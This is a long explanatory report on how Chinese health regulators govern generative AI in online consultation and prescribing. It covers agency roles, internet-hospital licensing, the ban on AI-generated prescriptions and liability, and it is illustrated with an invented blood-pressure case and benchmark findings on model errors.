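# How Chinese health regulators govern generative AI in diagnosis and prescribing

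## The regulators, the rules and a sample consultation

Chinese hospitals and clinics are adopting generative AI, which in medicine mostly means large language models, programs that produce text in answer to a prompt. These programs can question a patient, suggest a diagnosis and draft a prescription. The Chinese government encourages much of this work but requires that a doctor, not software, issue the prescription. Several agencies wrote the rules, some of which are older than the current models.

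China has no general statute on the subject. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter is by the Zhong Lun law firm, finds no law or regulation that even defines "digital healthcare". Separate regimes cover online consultation, medicine sales, medical software, health data and AI services. The field is already large. The National Health Commission (NHC), the country's health ministry, counted more than 3,300 internet hospitals at the end of 2024. An internet hospital is a licensed online service that belongs to or relies on a physical medical institution.

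### Who regulates what

The National Health Commission (NHC) and the local health commissions below it govern the practice of medicine, including consultations by app. The NHC's list of functions, *What we do* (2018), includes administrative measures for medical institutions and rules of practice for health professionals. The NHC shares the regulation of traditional Chinese medicine with a separate administration that it oversees.

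The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates medicines and medical devices as products. It registers them, manages their quality and handles risks that appear after they go on the market (National Medical Products Administration, 2019). Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The NMPA also manages the qualifications of licensed pharmacists, who therefore answer partly to a product regulator. The US-China Business Council's *China National Medical Products Administration* (2021) places the agency under the State Administration for Market Regulation, which also polices advertising. Important rules on medicines can therefore appear under the parent body's name.

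The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) governs online services. In its *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), the State Council, China's cabinet, put the CAC in charge of internet content nationwide and gave it powers of supervision and enforcement. The CAC's work now also covers data security, personal information and the filing of algorithms and generative AI services. Filing means registering a model or algorithm with the authority after a safety assessment and before offering it to the public. The CAC's AI rules apply to a company whether or not its product relates to health.

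Other agencies have smaller roles. The National Healthcare Security Administration decides what public insurance pays for, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the grading system for cybersecurity. Chambers lists six authorities that a typical internet hospital with AI features must deal with, each with its own filings, audits and inspections.

Provinces and cities repeat this arrangement on a smaller scale. The Xiamen Municipal Government's table of duties, *各部门主要职责分工*, puts the health authority in charge of institutions, staff and medical techniques, and the market regulator in charge of drugs, devices and licensed pharmacists. Local bodies also make rules. Beijing's health commission drafts the capital's health regulations, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Health Commission*, and the National Health Commission's (2022) supervision rules for online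 care require every province to write its own implementing measures. This leads to some unevenness, and Chambers advises lawyers to expect local regulators to differ in their views, especially on products that are the first of their kind.

### Acts and products

The NHC regulates medical practice, including who may diagnose, who may sign a prescription, and in what setting. The NMPA regulates medical products, including what a company may sell and for what purpose. Other countries also make this distinction. For example, a manufacturer needs permission to sell a scalpel and a surgeon needs a licence to operate with it, and neither permission replaces the other.

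With a scalpel, the product is easy to tell apart from the medical act, because the surgeon decides where to cut. A language model that proposes a drug is a product that performs part of the act. Registering it as a device would not give it a doctor's right to prescribe. A doctor's final signature would also not make it lawful for a company to sell unregistered software that requires registration.

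Each kind of rule has a weak point. Product rules depend heavily on intended use, which is what the maker says the product is for. Chambers points out that if two companies sold identical programs, only the one that advertised a diagnostic purpose would need to register its program as a device. Rules about diagnosing and prescribing apply however the software is labelled, but an inspector has to find out how the doctor worked, usually after the patient has left with the medicine.

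### Which rules bind

Chinese rules are ranked, and a rule's rank determines how much it can do. The ranking here comes mainly from the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The lower rows of the table fall outside that law's hierarchy, but they include much of the regulation of medical AI.

| Rank | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
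| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes; only the Constitution ranks higher | Basic Medical and Health Care and Health Promotion Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, if consistent with the laws | Regulation on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices |
| Local regulation | People's congress of a province or larger city, or its standing committee | Yes, within that area | A provincial health regulation |
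| Departmental rule | A ministry or similar body, by signed order of its head | Yes, within the department's field | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
| Local government rule | Government of a province or larger city | Yes, within that area | A provincial government's health measures |
| Normative document | An administrative agency, often by notice | Yes, but it cannot create licences or penalties | The 2022 supervision rules for online care |
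| Guideline | Usually one or more agencies | Usually creates no duties of its own | The 2024 reference guide to AI uses in health care |
| Standard | Standards bodies and ministries | Only if mandatory | Personal Information Security Specification |

A document's title is a poor guide to its rank. Under its *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), which sets the procedure for making administrative regulations, the State Council (China's cabinet) usually calls its regulations *tiaoli*, a word ministries may not use. But it may also call them "provisions" or "measures", and ministries use those words too. To determine a document's rank, a reader has to check who issued it and in what form.

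The word "trial" in a title means that a rule's makers expect to revise it, and has little to do with the rule's rank. Hospitals have to follow the trial version until the formal one arrives. The NHC's two main sets of measures on online care took effect in July 2018 with "(Trial)" in their names, and they are still the operative rules eight years later. Chambers describes the general sequence as policy, then pilots, then formal regulation.

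Much of health regulation takes the form of normative documents. The General Office of the State Council (2018), in *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*, defines these as published documents, below the level of regulations and rules, that affect people's rights and duties and have general binding force. The same notice bars agencies from using them to create licences or penalties, or to add to anyone's duties unlawfully. A prohibition in a normative document is therefore binding, but the punishment for breaking it has to come from a higher-level law or regulation. The 2022 supervision rules appear to be a normative document, since two agencies' general offices issued them by notice, without an order signed by a minister.

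Departmental rules are stronger, but a ministry may not use them to reduce citizens' rights, add to their obligations or expand its own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. All departmental rules have equal rank, so if an NHC rule and a CAC rule conflicted over the same chatbot, the State Council would decide. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* explains that the State Council can also annul a department's rule, which the legislature's Standing Committee cannot do outright.

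The non-binding documents at the bottom of the table still affect practice. The 2024 reference guide lists 84 uses of AI in health care and creates no obligations, but hospitals consult it when they write procurement specifications, and regulators consult it when they review risks. Recommended national standards are formally voluntary, but regulators refer to them so routinely in licensing and registration that Chambers considers compliance a practical necessity.

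### A request for more blood-pressure medicine

In an invented case of the kind these agencies have to deal with, a 38-year-old woman has high blood pressure, which a hospital doctor diagnosed last year. She takes one 5 mg tablet of amlodipine a day and is running out. She opens the hospital's app, asks for more, and adds that her readings at home have been "a bit high lately". This appears to be a repeat visit, a consultation for a condition already diagnosed, which is the main kind of care that Chinese rules allow online.

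A language model inside the app takes her history, asking about symptoms and other medicines. It suggests that her blood pressure is no longer under control and writes up the record. It proposes adding another common drug, valsartan, and drafts a prescription for both. A doctor reads the draft and signs, changes or discards it. If the doctor signs, a pharmacist checks the prescription and a courier delivers the tablets.

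Current models can attempt all the software's steps in the consultation. *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance* (Zhao, 2026) describes a shift from diagnostic tools to a "virtual physician assistant" that summarises records and generates reports. The models may not perform these steps well, and their errors fall into a few types that need different safeguards.

The best-known error is hallucination, in which the model produces a fluent, plausible statement with no basis in fact or in the patient's record. For example, the model writes in the record that the patient's blood pressure was 152 over 96 when she gave no figure. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning by language models, lists incorrect doses, fabricated diseases, unsuitable treatments and invented research citations among the forms of hallucination.

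Omissions are harder to see than errors. Suppose last year's blood test showed high potassium, which valsartan can raise further, and the model's summary leaves the test out. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but the summary still misleads the doctor. It therefore makes sense to count omissions separately from errors, as *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does when comparing models.

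A model might also misapply correct knowledge, for example by writing "twice a day" for a tablet that the patient should take once. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark built to keep its test cases out of models' training data, puts wrong dosage in the same grading category as violated contraindications and missed warning signs. It has another category for answers that ignore details the patient supplied and follow a generic template.

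Finally, the model may fail to ask necessary questions. Valsartan can seriously harm a fetus, so proposing it to a 38-year-old woman without asking about pregnancy is a dangerous mistake, even before the model writes the prescription. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that safety depends on the opening exchange as well as the final recommendation. In its opening example, a patient types a few words about vomiting and possible food poisoning, without giving an age or medical history, and immediately gets a long response.

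*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this last weakness. It used the hospital records of 437 real patients to build simulated ones, and had 12 language models play the doctor. Each model asked one question at a time, up to a limit, then wrote a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. An AI evaluator scored the results out of five by counting predefined types of failure, and clinicians checked the process.

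The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 for questioning skill, but only between 2.08 and 3.02 for how much of the relevant information they collected. They left out past medical history in roughly 62% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, did so in 93%. Nearly all the models failed to follow up more than 90% of uncertain answers, such as "a bit high lately". Medication safety scores fell in between, from 3.13 to 3.78. A fuller conversation improved the diagnoses far more than the treatment plans.

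These rates should not be applied directly to the woman with high blood pressure. Niu and colleagues drew their patients from intensive-care records, which describe much sicker people, and any interviewer will miss some of the history if the number of questions is capped. A hospital app could also give the model last year's record, leaving it less to ask. A polished interview that misses part of the history is still a concern, because it gives the doctor who reads it little reason for suspicion. The doctor can see an odd dose on the screen but not a question the model never asked, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when they should reject it, which is known as automation bias.

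A regulator who wants to prevent such errors, or to have someone catch them, can step in at many points in the case:

| Point in the case | What a rule can settle there | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases the model | Whether the public may use it | CAC |
| A company sells the software to the hospital | Whether it is a medical device that needs registration | NMPA |
| The hospital opens its app to patients | Whether the hospital may provide care online | NHC and provinces |
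| The patient asks for more tablets | Whether her condition is suitable for online care | NHC |
| The model takes the history | How much of the interview software may conduct, and what the patient must know about it | NHC, CAC |
| The model proposes valsartan | Whether the software is supporting a doctor's decision or replacing it | NHC, NMPA |
| The model drafts the prescription | Who counts as having issued it | NHC |
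| The pharmacist checks the prescription | Who may do the check, and what it must cover | NHC, NMPA |
| The pharmacy sends the tablets | Which medicines a seller may supply online | NMPA |
| Something goes wrong | What records exist, and who answers for the harm | NHC, provinces, courts |

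## How internet hospitals are licensed, recorded and held liable

The hospital app in the blood-pressure case operates under three NHC documents. Two are trial measures from 2018. *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）* covers online diagnosis and treatment in general, and *互联网医院管理办法（试行）* covers internet hospitals. The 2022 supervision rules set out how provinces and hospitals should police that care. All three documents predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the 2022 rules already mention AI.

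### The licence and the building behind it

Only a medical institution with a practice licence may treat patients online. A hospital that uses its own registered doctors can have the health authority add online care to its licence. If it also uses doctors registered elsewhere, it must apply to carry "internet hospital" as a second name. A technology company can obtain a separate licence for an internet hospital, but it must first sign an agreement with a physical institution, and it must apply again if it changes partners.

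An internet hospital can offer only the specialties that its physical partner has. For each clinical department it opens, the partner's matching department must have at least two senior doctors registered there. Doctors who work online need three years of independent clinical experience. The authority re-examines a separately licensed internet hospital every year. These conditions mean the regulator can inspect a physical site and withdraw a licence. Shu Ting, one of the main drafters of the 2022 rules, told *Health News* that supervision through physical institutions puts much of the responsibility on hospitals.

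Local authorities can adjust how substantial the building must be. Kunming, the capital of Yunnan province, obtained provincial approval to let outpatient clinics, as well as hospitals, set up internet hospitals. Shu (2026), in *昆明市互联网医院试点成效初显*, reports that the city now has 23 internet hospitals, 12 of them private. Nationally, Wang (2026), in *Initial online pediatric consultations offered*, gives an official count of 3,756 internet hospitals at the end of 2024, somewhat above the figure in Chambers, and 130 million online consultations that year. The work is spread very unevenly, and a Zhejiang health official described some internet hospitals to Yao as "zombies" that do almost nothing.

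Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that the licence fits the business. The general regulation on medical institutions requires applicants to submit floor plans and bed numbers. Zhou (2023) argues in *中国におけるインターネット医療の法規制* that companies offering care online do not match that description, which leaves their legal status unclear. The criticism is strongest for the companies that run the platforms, because a hospital operating online under a second name is already a medical institution.

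### Repeat visits and doubtful records

With few exceptions, an online doctor may only continue care that has already begun. Under the 2018 measures, the doctor must have the patient's records and establish that a physical institution has already diagnosed a common or chronic illness. The doctor can then prescribe online for that same diagnosis. The measures do not list the illnesses that qualify. Under one exception, a remote specialist may diagnose and prescribe for a new patient who is attending a physical institution, if the doctor there asks for the consultation.

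Article 18 of the 2022 rules requires the patient to provide a record with a clear diagnosis, which can be an outpatient or inpatient record, a discharge summary or a diagnosis certificate. The doctor keeps a copy and decides whether the visit counts as a repeat visit. The Zhejiang official told Yao that provinces had not dared to define "repeat visit" themselves before this.

This limit is a useful safeguard against model error, though its drafters had other reasons for it. A doctor who could examine the patient has already done the hardest part of the diagnosis before the model starts. The record also supplies some of the past history that models usually failed to collect in the tests by Niu and colleagues. But these benefits depend on the record being genuine, complete and about the right illness.

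Suppose the woman with high blood pressure was diagnosed at one hospital and is using another hospital's app. She uploads a photograph of her outpatient record in which the date is unreadable. The online doctor probably cannot look up the original. *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》* (Gu, Li and You, 2022), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, points out that the hospital that made the diagnosis is usually not the one providing the online visit. The 2022 rules require an internet hospital to share records with its own physical partner, but not with other hospitals. Article 17 requires patients to give their true identity and basic information, but no article requires the doctor to confirm an uploaded record with whoever issued it.

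The doctor can ask for a better copy, refuse, or accept what is there. A language model may make acceptance more likely. If it reads the photograph and writes "hypertension, diagnosed 2025" at the top of a neat summary, the doctor won't see that the date was unreadable unless they open the original. A forged record would go unnoticed in the same way. Ma Hongtian, who heads a digital health base in Hainan province, made a similar point about AI in small clinics that lack the equipment to collect data, saying that wrong data will certainly produce a wrong result (Zhen, 2026, *互联网医院告别流量竞赛*).

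Zhou finds a blanket ban on online first visits hard to apply. He would sort illnesses by risk and let informed patients choose online care for the milder ones. For some conditions, he would also accept the saved conversation between doctor and patient as proof of an earlier diagnosis. This would help honest patients who have lost their papers, but it would also let a patient establish a diagnosis by describing it well. It also seems poorly suited to a system in which software conducts and writes up the conversation.

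### When the doctor has to stop

Under Article 18, a doctor must stop an online consultation at once and direct the patient to a physical institution if the patient's condition has changed, the visit turns out to be a first visit, or online care is unsuitable for some other reason. Each institution must define its own conditions for stopping.

The 2018 measures on online diagnosis required the doctor to stop when a change in the patient's condition called for an examination in person. The 2022 wording drops that qualification. Read literally, it requires the doctor to stop after any change. In the blood-pressure case, the rules plainly allow the doctor to repeat last year's amlodipine. But if the model is right that the patient also needs valsartan, her condition has arguably changed, and the doctor should send her to a clinic instead of editing the draft. A doctor might reasonably reply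 that drifting readings are part of the same chronic illness and that repeat visits are meant for adjusting tablets. The rules leave that judgement to the doctor, who may know only that her readings were "a bit high lately".

A model could help here by flagging words that suggest a new symptom. It could also do harm by giving the doctor a finished draft of a treatment plan after a warning sign, when the rules call for the consultation to stop. The 2022 rules do not require software to recognise when a consultation should stop.

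Online first visits met strong resistance when the rules came out. Even in dermatology, where calls for them were loudest, some leading specialists objected that a rash may signal disease in an internal organ, according to Yao. In January 2026 the NHC allowed the first exception, a one-year pilot at two Beijing children's hospitals that covers growth and development, nutrition and skin disease. Li and Peng (2026), in *就医更便民 我国开启互联网诊疗首诊试点*, quote a paediatric view that children seen in these specialties are mostly stable, and that diagnosis relies heavily on questions and images such as photographs of the skin.

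Because patients in the pilot have no earlier diagnosis, the requirements for doctors are stricter. Doctors must hold the rank of attending physician or above, have at least a year's experience of online repeat visits on top of the usual three years' experience, and pass an assessment. The hospitals keep a list of approved doctors, a guardian must be present, and the duty to stop still applies. An evaluation is due in December 2026. The national insurance authority had already begun preparing for a wider rollout. Wang reports that by January 2025 it had taken steps towards pricing guidelines for online first visits. If the pilot spreads, models will be used with more patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

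### Who is treating the patient

Article 13 of the 2022 rules requires doctors to verify their identity before seeing a patient, so that the named doctor personally provides the care. Neither other people nor AI software may impersonate or replace the doctor. A separate article bans automatically generated prescriptions. The hospital must also display its online staff's electronic licences where patients can find them, and upload each person's identity number, photograph, qualifications and place of practice to the provincial platform.

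Article 13 became broader during drafting. According to Gu, Li and You, the 2021 draft required the doctor to "receive" the patient personally, while the final version requires the doctor to provide the diagnosis and treatment service. They conclude that the final version covers every step of online care and bars AI from replacing the doctor at any of them. They still accept doctors using AI as a reference, as in a physical clinic.

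The model's interview of the woman falls somewhere in between. If taking a history is a step in diagnosis, then a model that asks all the questions has arguably replaced the doctor for that step, even if a doctor reads the result. If the interview is more like a form that patients fill in while waiting, it is ordinary preparation. The second reading is easier to defend when the doctor goes on to ask their own questions. Article 13 does not define "replace", and the identity check cannot resolve the question because it shows only who logged in, not how much of the thinking that person did.

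### Records and the provincial platform

Every online visit must leave a complete, traceable record. The hospital must keep the case record for at least 15 years, as for any outpatient visit, and the written conversation, images, audio and video for at least three years. The 2021 draft would have required 15 years for both, which Gu, Li and You considered too strict and difficult in practice.

The Han Kun lawyers expect this trail to help regulators find prescriptions written by machines. It could, but the 2022 rules do not require a hospital to save the model's draft, the model's version or the doctor's changes. Without those, an investigator in the blood-pressure case would find a conversation, a record and a signed prescription for two drugs, but could not tell whether the doctor had thought of valsartan or had approved the model's suggestion in nine seconds. Hospitals can keep such logs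 voluntarily, and one that expects a dispute would be wise to do so.

Some of the record also goes to the province. Under the 2018 measures, a province must set up a monitoring platform before it admits any internet hospital, and connect it to each hospital's system for real-time supervision. Article 25 of the 2022 rules lists the main information the province should collect, including staff qualifications, the illnesses treated, electronic records and prescriptions, medicines used, complaints and adverse events. The province may collect only the minimum it needs. It analyses the data, regularly reports problems to the hospital and sets a deadline for fixing them. Where provinces have the means, Article 25 also encourages them to write rules for judging whether care was reasonable, and to apply those rules with AI and big data.

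The province's software may end up checking the work of other software. It should be good at detecting crude patterns, such as a prescription issued before the patient has described a symptom, or a doctor who signs hundreds an hour. It would have more trouble detecting a prescription that looks plausible but is wrong for the patient. If a model's summary leaves out last year's high potassium result and the province receives only that summary, its software will lack the result, just as the doctor did.

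Progress has been uneven across provinces. Yao found in 2022 that provincial platforms differed in what they monitored and in how much detail. Provinces have since written their own versions of the rules, such as Fujian's *福建省互联网诊疗监管实施办法（试行）* (2024), which also provides for a province-wide platform. Shu reports that Yunnan's platform monitors treatment, doctors' qualifications, prescription review and information security as care takes place. Hainan, where a single business park hosts more than 80 internet hospitals, was still planning automatic warnings for false prescriptions in November 2026. Zhen describes abuses from the industry's earlier years, including prescriptions that doctors merely signed and others issued within seconds, without any consultation.

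Kunming's figures show why a regulator might want such warnings. Its internet hospitals have provided 2.945 million consultations and issued 2.93 million online prescriptions, or more than 99 prescriptions for every 100 consultations. This doesn't prove abuse, since people often use repeat consultations to collect more of the same medicine, and one consultation can produce several prescriptions. But if doctors regularly stopped consultations and sent patients to a clinic, the gap between the two numbers would probably be wider.

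### What inspectors check in 2026

Inspectors also visit in person. Hospitals receive the national inspection plan for 2026 through provincial copies, such as *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划* (2026) from Fujian's health commission (福建省卫生健康委员会). Inspectors check the licences of internet hospitals and the physical institutions behind them, as well as the care provided online. When checking for insurance fraud, they look for forged records, invented services and misuse of doctors' signatures. They also sample important case records to see whether the tests, medicines and treatment were reasonable.

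No item mentions AI. *2026年云南省医疗国家随机监督抽查计划* (2026), Yunnan's copy, has the same wording on online care, which suggests that the omission is national. An inspector checking signatures or online treatment could still find a case of AI replacing a doctor, but the plan does not include checks of software logs or of the time a doctor spent on each draft.

Jiangsu's plan, *2026年江苏省卫生健康随机监督抽查实施方案* (2026), goes further. It lists internet hospitals separately and apparently covers all of them. Fujian, by comparison, samples 12% of hospitals in general, and at that rate a hospital would expect a random visit about once in eight years. Jiangsu's inspectors must check whether anyone has impersonated or replaced the doctor, and whether the hospital has issued false electronic prescriptions. This wording closely follows Article 13, though Jiangsu's plan too leaves out AI.

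Fujian's inspectors must impose a penalty where a law provides one. If a hospital breaches a policy requirement that carries no penalty, they issue a written supervisory opinion, and the health authority orders the hospital to correct the problem. Article 35 of the 2022 rules provides for offenders to be punished under existing laws, such as the Physicians Law. The covering notice, 福建省卫生健康委员会's *关于做好2026年国家随机监督抽查工作的通知* (2026), names online care as a priority and gives local authorities seven working days to publish a penalty.

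### Who pays for a wrong suggestion

If the doctor signs the draft, the woman takes valsartan, and it harms a pregnancy that nobody asked about, she first has to know which institution to pursue. Under Article 34 of the 2022 rules, an internet hospital with its own licence is legally responsible. If "internet hospital" is only a physical hospital's second name, the physical hospital is responsible. Companies that cooperate with either kind of hospital bear responsibility according to their agreement. Article 36 applies the same State Council regulations to medical accidents and disputes as in a physical clinic.

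Compensation then depends mainly on China's Civil Code. Under Article 1218, the medical institution pays if a patient is harmed during diagnosis or treatment and the institution or its staff were at fault. Article 1221 requires care that matches the level of medicine at the time. A competent doctor would ask a 38-year-old woman about pregnancy before prescribing valsartan, so in this case the hospital would probably pay. The software's suggestion is a weak defence, because Article 13 leaves the treatment with the doctor. The hospital could try to recover the money from a doctor who was grossly negligent, which might include one who signed drafts unread. The 2018 measures also require the physical institution or its commercial partner to buy liability insurance for doctors.

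Normally the patient has to prove fault, which is difficult when the hospital holds the evidence. Article 1222 presumes fault if the institution broke laws or other rules on diagnosis and treatment, if it concealed or refused to hand over records, or if it lost, forged, altered or unlawfully destroyed them. A patient's lawyer would argue that an unlawful first visit, or AI acting in the doctor's place, breaks such rules. A court would have to accept that Article 1222 covers the 2022 rules, even though they are only a normative document. The patient would still have to show that the breach caused the harm.

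A patient whose injury appears late may also lose evidence. She ordinarily has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the harm and who caused it, but a hospital can lawfully delete the conversation three years after the visit. The case record would survive, but the exchange showing which questions the model omitted might be gone.

The maker of the software could be liable under Article 1223, which covers defective medicines and medical devices. The patient may claim from the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover from a manufacturer that was responsible. The article applies only if the software is a medical device and a defect caused the wrong suggestion, and both points are open to dispute. A company that sold its model as a tool for writing records will deny that it is a device. It will also argue that all such models make occasional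 mistakes, that it warned the hospital, and that a doctor was there to catch them. If Article 1223 does not apply, the patient has to rely on general product liability, where it is debatable whether software on its own is a "product". The European Union's new directive expressly includes software.

The contract between the hospital and the software company will often determine who ultimately bears the loss. The 2022 rules require hospitals to sign agreements with their partners setting out each side's rights and duties, but do not specify how to divide the cost of a model's error. The patient is not a party to that contract and may never see it. Zhou observes that platforms sometimes try to avoid liability by claiming they have nothing to do with a doctor's conduct, and that existing rules do not specify when a platform must pay or for what. A platform that supplied both the app and the model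 would find that harder to argue, because its own software would be part of the conduct in question.

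## The ban on automatically generated prescriptions

China's ban on AI prescriptions comes from Article 21 of the 2022 supervision rules, which requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription in person and strictly forbids using "artificial intelligence etc." to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules do not define "automatically", so it is hard to tell whether a doctor may sign a prescription that a model has drafted.

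The rest of the article is mostly about selling medicines. Pharmacies may supply prescription medicines only with a doctor's prescription, and nobody may give a patient the medicine before the doctor has issued one. The article also bans compiling, for commercial purposes, figures on how much of a drug each doctor or department uses, which a drug company could use to decide whom to reward.

The drafters wrote that a doctor "issues" (*kaiju*) a prescription, a legal act, while software "generates" (*shengcheng*) one, which is closer to producing a text. The "etc." extends the ban to other automatic means, so a platform that fills in the same template for every customer cannot argue that its program is too simple to count as AI.

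### Medicine first, prescription afterwards

The NHC published its draft of the rules on 26 October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT appeared. It was concerned with software that helped online platforms sell medicine. Xinhua's *互联网诊疗监管细则公布* (2022) describes platforms where customers chose a medicine before the platform produced a matching prescription, sometimes with AI software. *New rules in pipeline to overhaul e-healthcare*, an article on the NHC's website, lists using AI "to give or approve prescriptions" among the industry's disorderly practices. Gu, Li and You also read Article 21 as a response to these practices.

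In this business the program had no real medical decision to make, because the customer had already picked the medicine and the prescription was paperwork for the sale. Wu Yiwen, a legal scholar at Wuhan University, told Wen Lijuan (2026, *处方药网售新规要求实名购药严禁人工智能替代审方*) that supplying the medicine first reverses the relationship between treatment and medication. The ban would therefore make sense even if AI never made a mistake.

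The draft barred other people and software from standing in for the doctor, but doctors could still see patients by video. Some early coverage misunderstood this. *China Mulls Banning Online Diagnosis* (Lin, 2021) reported that doctors would have to see all patients in person and that online consultations could soon disappear. Large online-care companies understood the draft correctly and welcomed it. One industry analyst, quoted on the NHC's website, expected it to protect firms that already followed the rules. This is plausible because competitors that skip the doctor have lower costs.

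### What the provinces added

None of the local bans that followed could be China's first, because the national ban already applied everywhere.

| Place | Date and status | Whom it covers | What it adds on prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Draft of 41 articles, August 2023; adoption unclear | Institutions offering online care | Little beyond the national text |
| Fujian | In force from 8 February 2024, for two years | Institutions offering online care | Checks for suspicious prescriptions |
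| Shanghai | In force from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2029 | Internet hospitals and other online care | Live communication with the patient before prescribing |
| Hunan | Insurance authority's notice, February 2025 | Internet hospitals that supply prescriptions to insurance-designated pharmacies | Adequate consultation, and routing through the insurance system |

Beijing's draft appeared when interest in ChatGPT was high. Liang (2023), in *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*, gave 16 September 2023 as the deadline for comments. Cao, in *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities*, wrote that the draft, if passed, would be the first explicit limit by a local government on generative AI in health care. Cao also mentioned the national restrictions of 2022, which the draft's ban closely follows but which are not specific to generative AI.

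The draft rules required doctors to write prescriptions themselves, according to Zhang Yushuo's *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (2023). This is stricter than the account in The China Project's *Beijing issues draft rules for AI prescriptions and telemedicine* (2023), which reported that AI could not prescribe "without human supervision", suggesting that supervised AI could.

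It is unclear whether Beijing adopted the draft. Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025) lists Beijing among the places that have issued bans, but it does not name a final text and may be referring to the draft. Hospitals in Beijing must follow Article 21 either way.

Fujian's measures list prescribing among the services that AI may not take over from doctors, and they direct the provincial platform to check that each prescription follows a consultation. The platform also looks for doctors who prescribe whatever patients order, write prescriptions to match existing purchase records, or prescribe more than the treatment needs. Where necessary, it may collect login times, IP addresses and device details, which could help detect a program using a doctor's account.

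These checks are better suited to the abuses of 2021 than to an honest repeat visit. The woman who opens the app and asks for more amlodipine appears to be ordering a prescription. Fujian's measures have also lapsed, unless the province renewed them in February 2026.

The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024) comes closest to describing what a doctor must do before prescribing. The doctor must review the patient's records, understand the patient's existing illnesses and medicines, and communicate with the patient in real time. Each prescription needs the doctor's electronic signature and becomes valid only after a pharmacist has checked it.

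The English version of Shanghai's measures forbids using "artificial intelligence or other automated means" to generate prescriptions. The translation probably explains why this wording, which covers any language model, looks broader than the national ban. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* translates Hunan's clause in almost the same words, though the Chinese wording of that clause is identical to Article 21.

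The Hunan Healthcare Security Administration, the province's public insurance authority, issued the Hunan notice, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025). Radio Free Asia attributes the notice to "health authorities" and dates it 25 February 2025, but a newspaper had printed its contents the day before. The notice concerns retail pharmacies that accept public insurance. Its AI clause, quoted in Red Star News' *禁止医院用AI生成处方，多年前已有此类规定* (2025), comes from a passage on the prescriptions those pharmacies fill. The notice requires internet hospitals to follow the 2022 rules and to consult properly with the patient or family.

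Hunan was thus applying an existing ban, and Global Times pointed out that other places had acted earlier. Hunan's notice stands out because a public insurer issued it. The insurer pays pharmacies, so a pharmacy that depends on insured customers has good reason to comply.

More recent notices also focus on pharmacies. In June 2026, three Jiangxi departments jointly banned AI-generated prescriptions and prescriptions written after the sale, according to Shu Haijun's *向“虚假问诊”“AI代开方”亮剑 江西开出治理处方药零售乱象第一方* (2026). They also barred pharmacies from using internet hospitals that supply such prescriptions. Hainan followed with retail measures in July, according to 陵水政府网's *全面禁止AI自动开方、虚假问诊！海南出台处方药零售管理新规* (2026).

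### When is a prescription automatic?

None of these documents specifies how much of the work a doctor has to do. Four versions of the blood-pressure case show that whether a doctor has done enough is easy to judge at the extremes but difficult in between.

Article 21 clearly bans a model from choosing a drug such as valsartan, filling in the prescription and sending it to the pharmacy. The ban applies even if the software attaches the doctor's electronic signature, because the doctor has not issued the prescription in person. Article 13, which forbids AI from replacing the doctor, would also prohibit this.

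The text of the ban leaves open whether a model may draft a prescription, filling in the drug, dose and quantity, if a doctor then reads and approves it.

A hospital could defend the practice by citing the Prescription Management Measures, the health ministry's general rules from 2007, which define a prescription as a document that a registered doctor issues to a patient in the course of treatment. On this view, the model's output is only a draft until the doctor signs it. The hospital could also argue that the ban's drafters were worried about platforms that skipped the consultation, whereas its doctor held one.

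The opposing argument is that a doctor's signature is not enough, because Article 21 requires the doctor to issue the prescription and separately bars AI from generating it automatically. If a signature satisfied both requirements, the second would be redundant. Gu, Li and You's broad reading of Article 13 also supports this view. But they think Article 21 as a whole adds nothing to the older prescription rules, which weakens the argument from redundancy. Drafters also sometimes repeat a rule to stop a particular abuse.

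The first reading seems better if the doctor has studied the record, spoken to the patient and considered the choice of drug. If the doctor approves whatever appears, the review is a formality and the prescription is effectively automatic. The lawyer Jiang Yang takes a similar view of the pharmacist's check, telling Wen that AI screening followed by a perfunctory check from a pharmacist is still a breach. Shanghai's and Hunan's consultation requirements help because an inspector can more easily find evidence that the doctor spoke to the patient than evidence that the doctor thought about the prescription.

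A model may recommend a drug such as valsartan, as long as the doctor decides whether to prescribe it and enters the drug and dose. The lawyer Fu Jian told Red Star News that doctors may use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, as a diagnostic aid. He added that a doctor who passes DeepSeek's prescription straight to a patient has endorsed it and is responsible for any accident.

Whether a doctor types a prescription or clicks to accept a model's draft may matter more legally than medically. A doctor can copy "valsartan 80 mg" from another window without thinking, or reject a completed draft after careful thought. Even so, a cautious hospital would leave the drug and dose fields blank and show the model's suggestion beside them. This puts the hospital on firmer legal ground but allows typing errors that a completed draft would avoid.

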